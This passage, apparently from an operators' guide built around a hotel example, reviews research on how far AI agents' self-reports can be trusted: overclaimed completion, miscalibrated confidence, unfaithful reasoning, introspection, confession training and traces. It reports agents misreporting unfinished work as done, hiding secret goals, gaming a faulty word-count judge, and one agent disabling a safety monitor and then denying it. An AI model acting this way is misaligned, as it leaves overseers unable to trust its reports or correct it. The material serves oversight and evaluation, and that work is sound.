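| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", based on a check of the previous version | A confirmation number that belongs to another guest's refund |

These shares cover only claims that users noticed and agents conceded, so they don't show how often agents make each kind of error. Users may be less likely to notice a miscounted list than a program that doesn't run.

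The examples also show that an agent can do a lot of real work and still make a false claim about it. In the "Done" case, the agent had combined the changes correctly and passed 225 tests. So a clerk who checks one part of a report and finds it accurate has learned little about the rest.

Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages (median three) to correct a false claim. The agent worked for a median of 5.6 minutes, but a few much longer cases raised the average to 12.7. This excludes time the agent spent waiting for the user, so the full delay was longer. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in a sample from other sessions.

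*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a much larger collection of 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of those episodes. That is about 3,640 episodes, or fewer than 18 per 100 sessions.

This is well below the 37.24% of reports that Yang and colleagues found to contain an unfaithful claim. The two studies count different things, but a lower figure from Tang and colleagues makes sense, since they could see only the misreports that a developer had caught and disputed. Agents also rarely corrected themselves. Among the 1,504 episodes of all kinds with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem unprompted in 2.99% and after an objection in 91.49%.

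Between February 2025 and April 2026, problems of all kinds became less frequent, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. This growth may partly reflect a change in how developers used agents. Misreporting was more common in command-line sessions, where developers tend to delegate larger jobs, and these sessions became more numerous later in the period. When Tang and colleagues analysed command-line and editor sessions separately, the increase in misreporting's share was not statistically significant in either.

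### Checking reports automatically

A second model can compare a report with the trace. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector on GPT-6 Astra, using their four categories to guide its checks. It splits a report into separate claims, looks in the trace for evidence on each, and gives a verdict with its reasons. For comparison, they gave the same model the same reports and traces and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

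On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, FaithDetector caught 86.98% of the unfaithful ones, compared with 59.71% for the simple question. Of the claims it flagged as unfaithful, 90.93% were, compared with 78.75% for the simple question. FaithDetector also scored higher on macro-F1, 93.06% to 80.42%. This measure combines missed claims and false alarms and gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful claims.

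FaithDetector still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, and some of its alarms were too strict. In one case, it flagged an agent for not confirming that a file existed, though a successful installation normally creates that file. Yang and colleagues tested it only on programming work, and they caution that their labels may share some of its errors. The hotel would also need its vendor to supply the traces. Even so, the simple question found nearly 60% of the unfaithful claims, so it is an easy first step for a vendor that checks nothing now.

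### Why agents overclaim

Developers train models partly by rewarding outputs that score well. Smyth and colleagues suggest that if the grader can't distinguish finished work from a convincing summary, training will reward the summary, and a report that mentions a gap may score worse than one that leaves it out. They also suggest that training tasks may have been easy enough for models to finish every time. If so, training would not have distinguished doing the work from reporting it done, and the difference would appear only in longer jobs. Neither explanation requires that the model intend to deceive, and the researchers tested neither.

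OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench were misleading. This suggests that honesty about impossible tasks doesn't carry over well to unfinished ones.

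### The laboratories' own figures

Developers publish their test results for a new model in a system card. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the unwanted behaviours found in coding work. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model.

In one evaluation, Anthropic gave the model the history of a coding job that contained clear signs of failure, such as failing tests, and asked it to summarise the work. A summary counted as dishonest if it didn't mention the failures. Anthropic chose histories in which an earlier model had misled the user, to make dishonest summaries more likely. The model's summaries were dishonest 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable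 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a software agency's review of the card.

Anthropic also used Claude to search 886 everyday uses of the model by its own staff for obvious problems. In 16 of them (1.8%), the model had reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. One employee asked it to rebuild a revenue report, and it declared the result "verified end-to-end" without running it. The employee ran it immediately and got an error. In another 41 uses, the model had stated an unverified guess as fact. For example, it called a software release healthy after looking for only one type of error, while 77,000 errors of another type accumulated.

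These figures and OverclaimBench's can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because they measure different situations. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 gave misleading reports in 40 of 100 runs and in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews.

The 1.8% is a share of all uses, including the many in which the agent finished the work. If the hotel's agent misreported nine of its 12 failures in a month of 600 requests, a rate close to Fable 5's 75.5%, only 1.5% of its reports would be misleading. A clerk who believed every report of success would nearly always be right, but a manager who relied on the agent's admissions to find its failures would find only three of the 12.

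The 4.6% needs a different explanation, because every history in that test contained a failure. The evidence was already in the model's input, and the model only had to write a summary. In OverclaimBench, nothing in the history marks a file as unread, so the agent has to compare what it has opened with what it was asked to review. Models may have become good at reporting error messages but still be poor at noticing that something is missing. Anthropic calls its tests relatively simple and less predictive of long tasks, where it expects these failures to be most likely.

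Each study's results also depend on how it found problems. Claude searched staff sessions for errors that would stand out to a colleague, so it could easily have missed a skipped file that OverclaimBench would count.

Newer models are not necessarily more honest in every respect. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its other recent models, because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. This matters to a hotel whose vendor writes the agent's standing instructions. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that, in tests on biological research, Mythos 5.2 overestimated the novelty of its minor variations on existing work. An operator could not catch this misjudgement of the work's value by comparing the model's claims with a trace.

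### When a failed agent has to give a verdict

An agent can avoid saying whether it succeeded when it writes a summary, but not when it has to answer yes or no. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), models controlled a simulated two-armed robot by writing code. Each system attempted 25 tasks, such as stacking objects, three times each. The agent was supposed to end each attempt with a command stating whether it had succeeded, and a hidden program then checked the result.

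The researchers analysed the verdicts of three systems in most detail. Their failed attempts ended as follows:

| System | Failed attempts | Admitted failure | Claimed success | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's harness | 20 | 14 (70.0%) | 3 (15.0%) | 3 (15.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5 in the researchers' harness | 38 | 14 (36.8%) | 13 (34.2%) | 11 (28.9%) |
| Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's harness | 41 | 12 (29.3%) | 11 (26.8%) | 18 (43.9%) |

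All the attempts without a verdict had hit a limit on time or tool calls. Among the remaining attempts, GPT-6 Astra admitted 82% of its failures and Opus 5 admitted 52% in both harnesses. The apparent difference between the two Opus systems therefore came from how often they ran out of time or calls. Operators should treat a missing verdict as "unknown" and have somebody check the outcome.

The clerk starts with the agent's verdict and has to decide whether to believe it. When GPT-6 Astra claimed success, it was right in 54 of 57 cases (95%). Opus 5's claims of success were right 73% of the time in both harnesses. Admissions of failure were correct in 40 of 42 cases across the three systems, which makes them much more reliable than Opus 5's claims of success. These figures come from one simulated robot and one fixed scene per task. The hotel agent's high success rate would make its claims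 of success more reliable than these.

### Which claims to trust, and how to ask for them

Admissions of failure have been the most reliable of agents' reports about their own work. When an agent reports that it could not do something, the clerk should usually believe it and act on it. But an admission can understate the problem. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 found that a program was counting people of unknown age as zero years old, which distorted the average. It reported this to the user, but described the error as a "convention" and left it in place. The older Opus 4.8 corrected the error and explained the change.

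Narrow statements about particular actions are often true. In many of the disputed reports that Yang and colleagues examined, the agent had made the edit or run the test it described but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Claims of completeness, such as "all", "in full", "verified" and "done", have been the least reliable. They are worth checking against the system of record whenever money or a guest's room depends on them.

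The OverclaimBench instructions already asked for a general statement of scope, and that was not enough. More specific requests seem to work better. Anthropic tested whether models would disclose that they had come across leaked answers while solving a problem. Mythos 5 failed to report the leaks in about 25% of cases, even when explicitly instructed to. But when asked specifically in a follow-up message whether they had seen leaked information, Claude models admitted it in the vast majority of cases. Describing the use of leaked answers as "cheating" made every Claude model tested less likely to mention it in its report.

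That experiment was about forbidden information, not unfinished work, so its lessons may not fully apply here. Still, it suggests that the clerk should follow the agent's report with a direct, neutral question rather than an accusation, which may get a less honest answer. For example, the clerk could ask, "Did you look at the payment ledger after requesting the refund?"

Yang and colleagues propose that when an agent says it has finished something, it should name the item, the conditions under which it checked, the record that supports the claim and anything still unverified. They haven't tested whether this leads to better decisions. The hotel's standing request could be "For each refund, give the amount and the payment company's reference number, and list anything you did not finish or check." The agent could still invent a reference number, but the clerk would find out by looking up the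 number in the ledger.

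## Reports of confidence, reasons and inner condition

A clerk who doubts the refund message can ask the agent how sure it is that the money went out and why it refunded a booking sold as non-refundable. The clerk can also ask whether it is allowed to refund that much, whether it broke any of the hotel's rules, and whether anything is wrong with it. The agent will answer each question fluently, but the model has good access to some of the facts involved and almost none to others.

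### Confidence

Suppose the agent writes that it is 90% sure the refund went through. An operator needs a track record to judge that figure, because a 90% chance leaves room for failure and one refund cannot show whether the figure was right. An agent's confidence is calibrated if, among all the tasks it gives confidence p, a fraction p succeed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) writes this as Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

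Suppose the agent reports 90% confidence on each of 60 requests and 60% on each of another 40. If 45 of the 60 succeed (75%) and 20 of the 40 succeed (50%), the agent is overconfident by 15 percentage points in the larger group and 10 in the smaller. Its expected calibration error is the average of these gaps weighted by group size, which is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13 points.

An agent that completes 98% of its requests and reports 98% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the operator find the failures. Finding them requires lower confidence figures for failures than for successes. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Figures assigned at random would score about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

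The model generates its reported chance of success from the task and the history of the run, without any direct measurement of that chance. Errors and retries in the history can therefore lower the figure, but a false success message from a website cannot.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, then showed each finished solution to a second agent built on the same model and asked how likely the solution was to be correct. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73% and the true success rate was 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models would solve more of these tasks, which would narrow the gap even if their estimates stayed the same.

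The estimates were also poor at ranking successes above failures, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58. Estimates made before any work began did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. When they told the reviewing agent to look for bugs, calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one case, a reviewer without that instruction gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later part of the program would still drop the data and gave the fix 25%. The fix failed. GPT's improvement came from lowering all its estimates by about the same amount, so it got no better at picking out failures. Still, the clerk would probably do better to ask "What could have gone wrong with this refund?" than "Are you sure?"

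*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' stated confidence separated successes from failures much better at the last step than halfway through. The agents, built on five models, searched the web to answer hard research questions and stated their confidence at every step. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, the success rate was 31%, and the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, was no better than 0.60. At the last step the AUROC reached 0.85, although the agents were still overconfident, with average confidence at 65%. The researchers attribute the change to the agents' habit of abandoning one line of search for another, since confidence in an abandoned line has little bearing on the final answer.

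Differences between the tasks may explain why these results don't match Kaddour and colleagues' near-chance rankings at the end of a task. An agent that has searched for an hour without finding a name has that failure in its history, whereas a faulty program can look just like a good one. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) supports this explanation. On a set of tasks where failed runs show no obvious errors, agents' stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.72, while an estimate based on the outcomes of similar earlier tasks reached 0.86. A hotel could make a similar estimate by recording the outcomes of the agent's tasks in a notebook. If four of the last ten refunds to prepaid cards failed, the clerk should check the next one whatever the agent says.

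The clerk could still use final confidence to decide which requests to check first. Li and colleagues treated any final confidence below 80% as a warning. The warnings were right 95% of the time and caught 46% of the failures, but their accuracy was partly due to the high failure rate, since 62% of all runs failed. These results imply that about 4% of successful runs also set off a warning. If the same rates held for the hotel's 600 monthly requests, 12 of which fail, the clerk would get about 29 warnings, of which only five or six would be real failures. Checking about one warning a night to find nearly half the failures seems worth doing, though the rest would be among the unflagged requests.

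The clerk would need to choose the threshold separately for each model. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), which tested agents on computer-aided design, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both had an average confidence of 0.98, but Sonnet succeeded in all 39 of its attempts and DeepSeek in 54%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes more generally that such scores can rank cases but can't serve as probabilities until someone has corrected them against results. Upgrading to a newer model may not help, since *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 single questions, found that newer models were not always better calibrated.

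Developers can train agents to report calibrated confidence. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model at each step with 1 − (c − Y)², where c is its stated chance of success and Y is 1 if the task eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average reward is highest when the stated chance is accurate. If the true chance is 60%, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.76, while stating 100% gives only 0.60. In a simulated household, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could tell from the first step which tasks it tended to fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task. This limits its use to the clerk, who is asking about one particular attempt.

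An agent's working notes often show signs of doubt that its report omits. *CURA*, the study of an agent that operates desktop programs, searched the agent's notes for phrases that signal a change of approach and found them in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. The failed runs were 2.4 times as long, which accounts for part of the difference. One agent wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" during a task that it later reported as done.

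### Reasons

Suppose a guest with a non-refundable booking writes that a friend on the hotel's staff promised her a refund. The agent refunds her €140 and, when the clerk asks why, cites the cancellation policy. That explanation gives the real cause only if the agent would have paid her because of the policy even without the remark about the friend.

When a model explains an action afterward, it can reread everything in its history, including the reasoning, often called a chain of thought, that many models write before they answer or act. But the explanation is newly generated text, and it can be a sensible justification that played no part in the decision.

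Researchers test whether a model's reasoning discloses what influenced its answer by asking a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, they know it was the cause and can check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran such tests in 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and that for some kinds of hint the reasoning acknowledged the influence only 25% of the time.

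That paper compares the reasoning that models write before answering with the answers that users see. In 55.4% of cases, the reasoning acknowledged the hint and the answer did not. The opposite almost never happened. If the hotel's agent behaved like this, its reasoning might mention the friend while its message to the clerk cited only the policy. A clerk who wants to know why an agent acted should therefore ask the vendor for access to its written reasoning, although that can also leave out a cause.

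The percentages are uncertain because they depend on the grader. *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion study, scored the same kind of reasoning with two automatic graders. One judged 69.7% of it faithful and the other 82.6%. They differed most, by 43 percentage points, on hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. Researchers evidently don't yet agree on what counts as admitting an influence.

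The clerk rarely needs to know the true cause. To decide whether the refund should stand, the clerk can check the terms of the booking to see whether the policy allows it. The cause matters when the same mistake might happen again. To find it, someone has to repeat the case without the guest's remark, and only the vendor can do that safely, on a test copy that can't move money.

### Tools and permissions

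An agent's statement that it can refund up to €500 is true if the payment company will accept a €500 refund from it now. That depends on settings in the harness and at the payment company, and the model has no direct access to either. Its input contains tool descriptions written earlier and the results of its calls. If the owner lowered the limit to €100 last week and nobody updated the description, the agent will keep saying €500 until a refund fails.

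The harness is better placed than the model to report the agent's condition because it holds the actual list of connected tools and permissions and receives the error when an access key has expired. The model can detect the problem only if the harness passes on the error in a form the model can recognise.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) measured how often agents notice faults planted in their tools, across 1,920 trials with six models. When a tool reported an error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When a tool returned a wrong value in the normal format, they did so in 58.8%. The second figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Telling the agents to check after every call did not close the gap between the two kinds of fault.

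An agent may also make up information it doesn't have. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed stated a value they didn't have, or made up a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on their instructions. Nearly all of these cases occurred when the tool's response did not mark the failure as a failure. When it did, the agents reported the failure honestly. So if the agent tells the clerk that "the payment system is down for maintenance", the refund did fail, but the agent may have made up the maintenance.

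A vendor can fix this problem fairly easily by making the harness label every failed call clearly. It can also require evidence for each claim. In tests by Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, this requirement cut false reports of success after tool failures from 22.8% to 0.8%. For questions about permissions, the clerk should check the harness's settings page and the payment company's account page instead of asking the agent. If the vendor offers no such page, the clerk can rely only on what the agent reports.

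### Inner condition

A card terminal can check its printer, memory and connection and show a fault code. When the clerk asks an agent whether it is working properly, no such checks happen unless the harness runs them. The model generates an answer, and "I'm operating normally" is a likely one whether or not it is true.

Models have some access to their own internal states. In Anthropic's experiments for *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers injected a known concept into a model's internal activity, told the model that this might happen, and asked whether it noticed anything. In one trial, the concept was text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought and identified it. Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20% of the time when the concept was injected at the best place and strength.

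Later work on smaller models found higher detection rates, but they varied widely between concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) injected each of 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B 100 times. The model detected 38.2% of injections on average. It detected 55 of the concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others. It easily detected garlic and thunderstorms, but never irony or pillows.

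False alarms matter just as much to a clerk. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found no false alarms in 30 trials without an injection for a Qwen model, and none in 50 for a Llama model. With so few trials, the true rates could still be several per cent. When these models detected an injection, they often named the wrong concept, so they could register that something was unusual without identifying what it was.

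A model's answers about its own state also depend heavily on what it has just read. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B judged whether an injection had occurred with 75.2% accuracy. After it read a document supporting the idea that models can introspect, accuracy fell to 37.9%, largely because it reported an injection in 97% of the cases without one. A vendor that writes "you can monitor your own state and should report any problem" into an agent's instructions might cause similar false reports.

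None of these experiments involved a fault that a hotel would meet, such as an expired key or an outdated price list, which leaves no foreign pattern in the model's internal activity for it to detect. The nearest everyday equivalent is an agent noticing its own mistakes, and how often that happens varies by the kind of work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that programming agents' reasoning overlooked the error in 76% of cases, yet they solved 72% of the tasks because failing tests exposed the errors. Agents that operate a computer's screen usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19%, since they had no such feedback to confirm a repair. In neither case would an operator have learned much about the result by asking the agent whether it was working properly.

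### Broken rules

An agent should be able to report whether it broke a rule, but it can deny doing so even when the relevant facts are in its input. If the hotel's instructions forbid refunds above €100 without approval, the model's input contains both the rule and the €140 refund, and the model only has to compare them to answer correctly. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor while rewriting a program. TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent denied this when researchers asked, despite the evidence.

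Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, deliberately produced such denials. They gave GPT-4.1 a hidden goal, such as booking flights on only one airline however expensive, and told it to keep the goal secret. When asked afterwards whether it had any hidden goals, it always said no. They then trained it on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said honestly whether its answer was true. The trained model admitted its hidden goals almost every time, with false admissions in at most 1% of cases. It disclosed its instructions whether or not it had carried them out. This would be useful to a hotel, for example, if its vendor had secretly told the agent to steer guests towards a partner's restaurant.

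OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a broader method, which its researchers tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The model first answers a request, and training rewards the answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and style. Then a system message, an instruction from the developer's side, asks for a second output called a confession. The confession lists every explicit or implied instruction that the answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or judgement calls. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and then admits to cheating keeps any reward it gained that way and also earns the reward for honesty.

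In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, though the real counts were different. In its confession, it said it had not met the requirement. The researchers had deliberately trained the model with a judge that counted words badly. The model got better at fooling this judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its failures.

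A confession can turn out in four ways, shown here for the hotel's refund limit:

| | The agent confesses | The agent does not confess |
|---|---|---|
| **It refunded €140 without approval** | True positive: the clerk learns of a real breach | False negative: the breach stays hidden |
| **It kept to the limit** | False positive: the clerk investigates for nothing | True negative: nothing to report |

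OpenAI's main result was a false-negative rate of 4.4%, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. This is the percentage of all answers in which the model broke an instruction and did not confess. Because the total includes the many answers in which the model followed its instructions, the share of violations left unconfessed is higher. Particle News' *OpenAI tests confession channel to get AI models to admit misbehavior* reports that the model confessed to an average of 74.3% of its violations, which leaves about one in four unconfessed. If both averages described a single set of 1,000 answers, about 171 would break an instruction, and the model would confess to 127 of those but not the other 44.

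*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, reports that the model confessed at least half the time in 11 of the 12 evaluations. In the five that tested for invented facts, it also confessed to inventing facts when it hadn't in about 11% of answers. A clerk would therefore have to check answers whether or not the model confessed.

Most missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. This is a serious limit for an operator, because an agent that misread the refund policy will sincerely report that it followed it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model may honestly answer the questions it is asked and still leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. In a test where models had a motive to do badly on purpose, the paper's model often admitted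 giving wrong answers without admitting why. It reported its actions better than its reasons, much as in the experiments with hints.

### Will honesty stay the easiest answer?

Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth in a confession takes less effort than constructing a lie. They don't assume that the judge of confessions is hard to fool. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance. Training will then favour the trick. In the confession, a lie might also fool the judge half the time, but the model can point to the trick it used. If the judge accepts that honest account more than half the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average than a lie.

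The objection is that these odds could reverse as models improve. A more capable model might cut corners in ways that the judge would rarely notice and might not understand even when explained. Suppose the judge catches a false report of "no problems" only once in 100 cases but wrongly rejects an honest, complicated account once in 20. Concealment then succeeds 99% of the time and honesty 95%, so the same training that now encourages confession would teach the model to hide its most subtle misconduct. The model could also confess to a few trivial faults and collect most of the reward.

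Defenders of the method can reply that the model would have to predict the judge's blind spots almost perfectly. If it is unsure what the judge will notice, admitting a fault and supplying the proof is the safer choice. Developers can increase that uncertainty by giving the judge more computing time than the model has and by penalising omissions heavily. They can also plant shortcuts and reward the model for honestly reporting those the judge would have missed. This works only if the habit of honest reporting carries over from planted cases to real ones. *Spilling the Beans* gives some reason for hope, since practice at admitting wrong answers to school questions carried over to admitting secret goals. A model that could recognise the planted cases might still behave differently elsewhere.

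The objection matters little for a hotel at present, because an unapproved €140 refund is easy to describe and verify. It matters much more for work that the judge can't follow. The published tests don't settle it, because they gave the model incentives to misbehave in its answers but little reason to lie in its confessions. The blogger abhishuoza tested the harder case on a small model by adding instructions that pushed it towards dishonesty. Its confessions stayed honest except under an explicit jailbreak, an instruction designed to override its training. They also depended heavily on whether the model could check its own work.

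### What operators can get now

No vendor appears to offer operators a trained confession report as a product feature. OpenAI called its confession method a proof of concept and had not trained it at large scale. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service the company does provide, in which an outside monitor reviews an agent's reasoning and actions, sends alerts to the developer's software, and can stop some conversations. The monitor works with a delay, so a refund may already have gone out when the alert arrives, and stopping the agent doesn't reverse the refund. OpenAI tells developers to show the error to whoever is responsible for the task and to check the task's state and the tool records. The clerk will see an alert only if the hotel's vendor has built a screen for it.

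The clerk can still ask an ordinary agent about its conduct, preferably one rule at a time, with a question such as "Did you refund more than €100 to anyone tonight without approval?" A "yes" is worth acting on immediately, but a "no" is less reliable because the model may never have been trained to confess. The clerk can check a "no" against the payment ledger in a minute.

The table ranks the kinds of self-report, including the completion reports discussed earlier, from most to least reliable. The order is a judgement, because no study has compared them all on the same agents.

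| Self-report | How far to rely on it | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| "I could not do this" | Usually believe it and act, though the problem may be larger than described | The system of record |
| "I broke this rule" | Investigate at once; some confessions are false | The rule, compared with the trace |
| "I'm not sure this worked", at the end of a task | Check this task first | The system of record |
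| "I did this particular thing" | Often true, but check it when money is involved | The trace for the action, the system of record for its result |
| "Everything is done", or "I'm 95% sure" | Weak; depends on the model's record on similar work | The system of record, and a log of past results |
| "I can do this", or "I have no access to that" | A guess based on descriptions that may be out of date | The harness's settings and the outside service's account page |
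| "I broke no rules" | Little; the agent may have misunderstood the rule or may deny the breach | The rule, compared with the trace and the system of record |
| "I did it because..." | Useful as a justification to check, poor as evidence of the cause | The written policy; for the cause, the vendor's repeat of the case on a test copy |
| "I'm working normally" | Not at all | The harness's health checks and recent outcomes in the system of record |

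## Traces and the tools that display them

Unlike a self-report, a trace comes from the harness rather than the model, so its record of a refund request and the payment company's response stays the same whatever the model later tells the guest.

The trace also includes the model's own words. Anthropic's *セッショントレーシング*, a Japanese documentation page on session tracing, advises developers to instruct the agent to explain its reasoning in the trace, though these explanations are still self-reports.

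### One refund, span by span

A trace consists of spans. Each span records one operation, with its name, start time, duration and other details called attributes. Every span except the first also includes the identifier of its parent, the larger operation it belongs to. Software uses these identifiers to draw the run as a tree.

Suppose the guest with the cancelled flight writes at 1:12 a.m., when the payment company's service is slow. Her trace might look like the one below. The span names follow *Inside the LLM Call*, a guide from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for such records.

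| Span | Start | Duration | Tokens in / out | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| invoke_agent hotel_agent | 0.0 s | 19.6 s | 8,210 / 295 | Conversation number |
| ↳ chat | 0.0 s | 2.1 s | 1,850 / 60 | Stopped to call a tool |
| ↳ execute_tool get_booking | 2.1 s | 0.4 s | | Input: booking 4471. Result: flexible rate, €140 deposit paid |
| ↳ chat | 2.5 s | 1.9 s | 2,020 / 75 | Stopped to call a tool |
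| ↳ execute_tool issue_refund | 4.4 s | 10.0 s | | Input: booking 4471, €140. Error: timeout |
| ↳ chat | 14.4 s | 1.8 s | 2,110 / 70 | Stopped to call a tool |
| ↳ execute_tool issue_refund | 16.2 s | 1.1 s | | Input: booking 4471, €140. Result: accepted, reference R-2093 |
| ↳ chat | 17.3 s | 2.3 s | 2,230 / 90 | Finished: message to the guest |

The top row is the agent span, which covers the whole run. Its children are four model calls, labelled "chat", and three tool calls. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and vendors usually charge by the token. The input grows from 1,850 to 2,230 tokens because the harness resends the whole history with each model call.

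The tree shows why the guest waited almost 20 seconds. The four model calls took 8.1 seconds in total, and the first refund request timed out after 10 seconds.

The clerk should worry about the timeout row, because a timeout means only that the harness stopped waiting for an answer. The payment company may have received the first request and paid it, in which case the second request paid the guest again. The trace shows that the agent retried without checking the ledger, but the clerk needs the ledger itself to find out whether €140 or €280 went out.

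The trace also contains no ledger lookup after the refund, so a message saying the agent had checked on the money would overstate what it did. The trace contains no call to cancel the room either, so the hotel is still holding it.

Harnesses build the tree in different ways. Anthropic's software kit for building agents splits each tool call into the wait for permission and the execution, so a reader can tell a slow payment company from a refund that is waiting for the owner's approval. The kit also places a subagent's spans under the tool call that started it. A reader can then see what each subagent opened without relying on the main agent's summary, which is useful because Smyth and colleagues found that agents that delegate rarely disclose gaps in their reviews.

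### Shared names, and what harnesses record by default

OpenTelemetry standardises telemetry, the records and measurements that software sends out about its own operation. The standard includes a format for sending the data and a set of "semantic conventions", which give each recorded detail an agreed name so that one company's dashboard can interpret data from another company's agent.

The older conventions covered operations such as web requests and database queries. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, OpenTelemetry formed a group for generative AI in April 2024. The group started with model calls and later added agents, tool calls, message content and quality scores. The conventions define a standard place to record these scores, but another program has to produce them.

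OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sorts the details of an agent's run by how strongly developers are expected to include them. The table lists the main details, with questions they could answer at the hotel.

| Level | Details | Question for the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Kind of operation, model provider | Was this step a model call or a tool call? |
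| Required where they apply or are available | Type of error, agent's name and version, conversation number, model requested | Did the step fail? Has the vendor changed the agent? |
| Recommended | Tokens used, why the model stopped, which model answered | What did it cost? Is this the same model as last week? |
| Opt-in | Instructions to the model, messages | What did the guest ask for, and what did the agent reply? |

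The record also omits tool inputs and results, the details an operator most needs, unless someone opts in. With the default settings, the second refund row would contain the tool's name, a duration of 1.1 seconds and no error. The row would look the same if the agent had refunded €1,400 or the wrong guest.

Tracing defaults differ between products. Anthropic's kit exports nothing until a developer switches telemetry on, and recording content requires further settings. OpenAI's *Tracing* describes tracing as on by default for new sessions, with a dashboard that displays each step's recorded inputs and outputs. A hotel should ask its vendor now whether the agent's traces include tool inputs and results, because nobody can recover them later for a run that didn't record them.

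### The privacy cost

Recording content is opt-in because the content is often sensitive. Guests write to a hotel about illnesses, divorces and when their homes will be empty. A trace with full content copies all of this to the vendor's systems, and perhaps to another company that stores the vendor's telemetry. Anthropic tells developers to leave content recording off unless the systems receiving the content are approved to store such data.

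Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector for Office agents* gives an example of what a full record contains. For its agents in Microsoft Office, a customer can receive the user's message and each tool call's input and output, unredacted and up to 4,000 characters apiece. Each tool span also shows whether the call read or changed something, and whether the user approved that specific action, had given standing approval or had put it off for later review. All of these details would help a hotel review refunds. The record omits the text of the agent's replies, so an auditor checking for overclaims would need to get the replies from another source.

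Keeping content out of traces doesn't remove the risk. In *Where Sensitive Data Hides in OpenTelemetry Pipelines, and How to Find It*, Kröhling (2026), who works for a company that sells telemetry-checking tools, describes finding a password in a bank's telemetry records. Someone had put the password in the command that started a program. The recording software copied the whole command into a description of the program, attached that description to every span and sent it to the bank's observability vendor. The program was ordinary banking software, but an agent's harness can also have secrets in its start-up settings.

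A vendor can limit what a trace records. For refunds, it could record the booking number, the amount, the payment reference and any error, and leave out the guest's messages. The clerk can already see most of these recorded details in the booking system and the ledger, so displaying them in a trace exposes little more.

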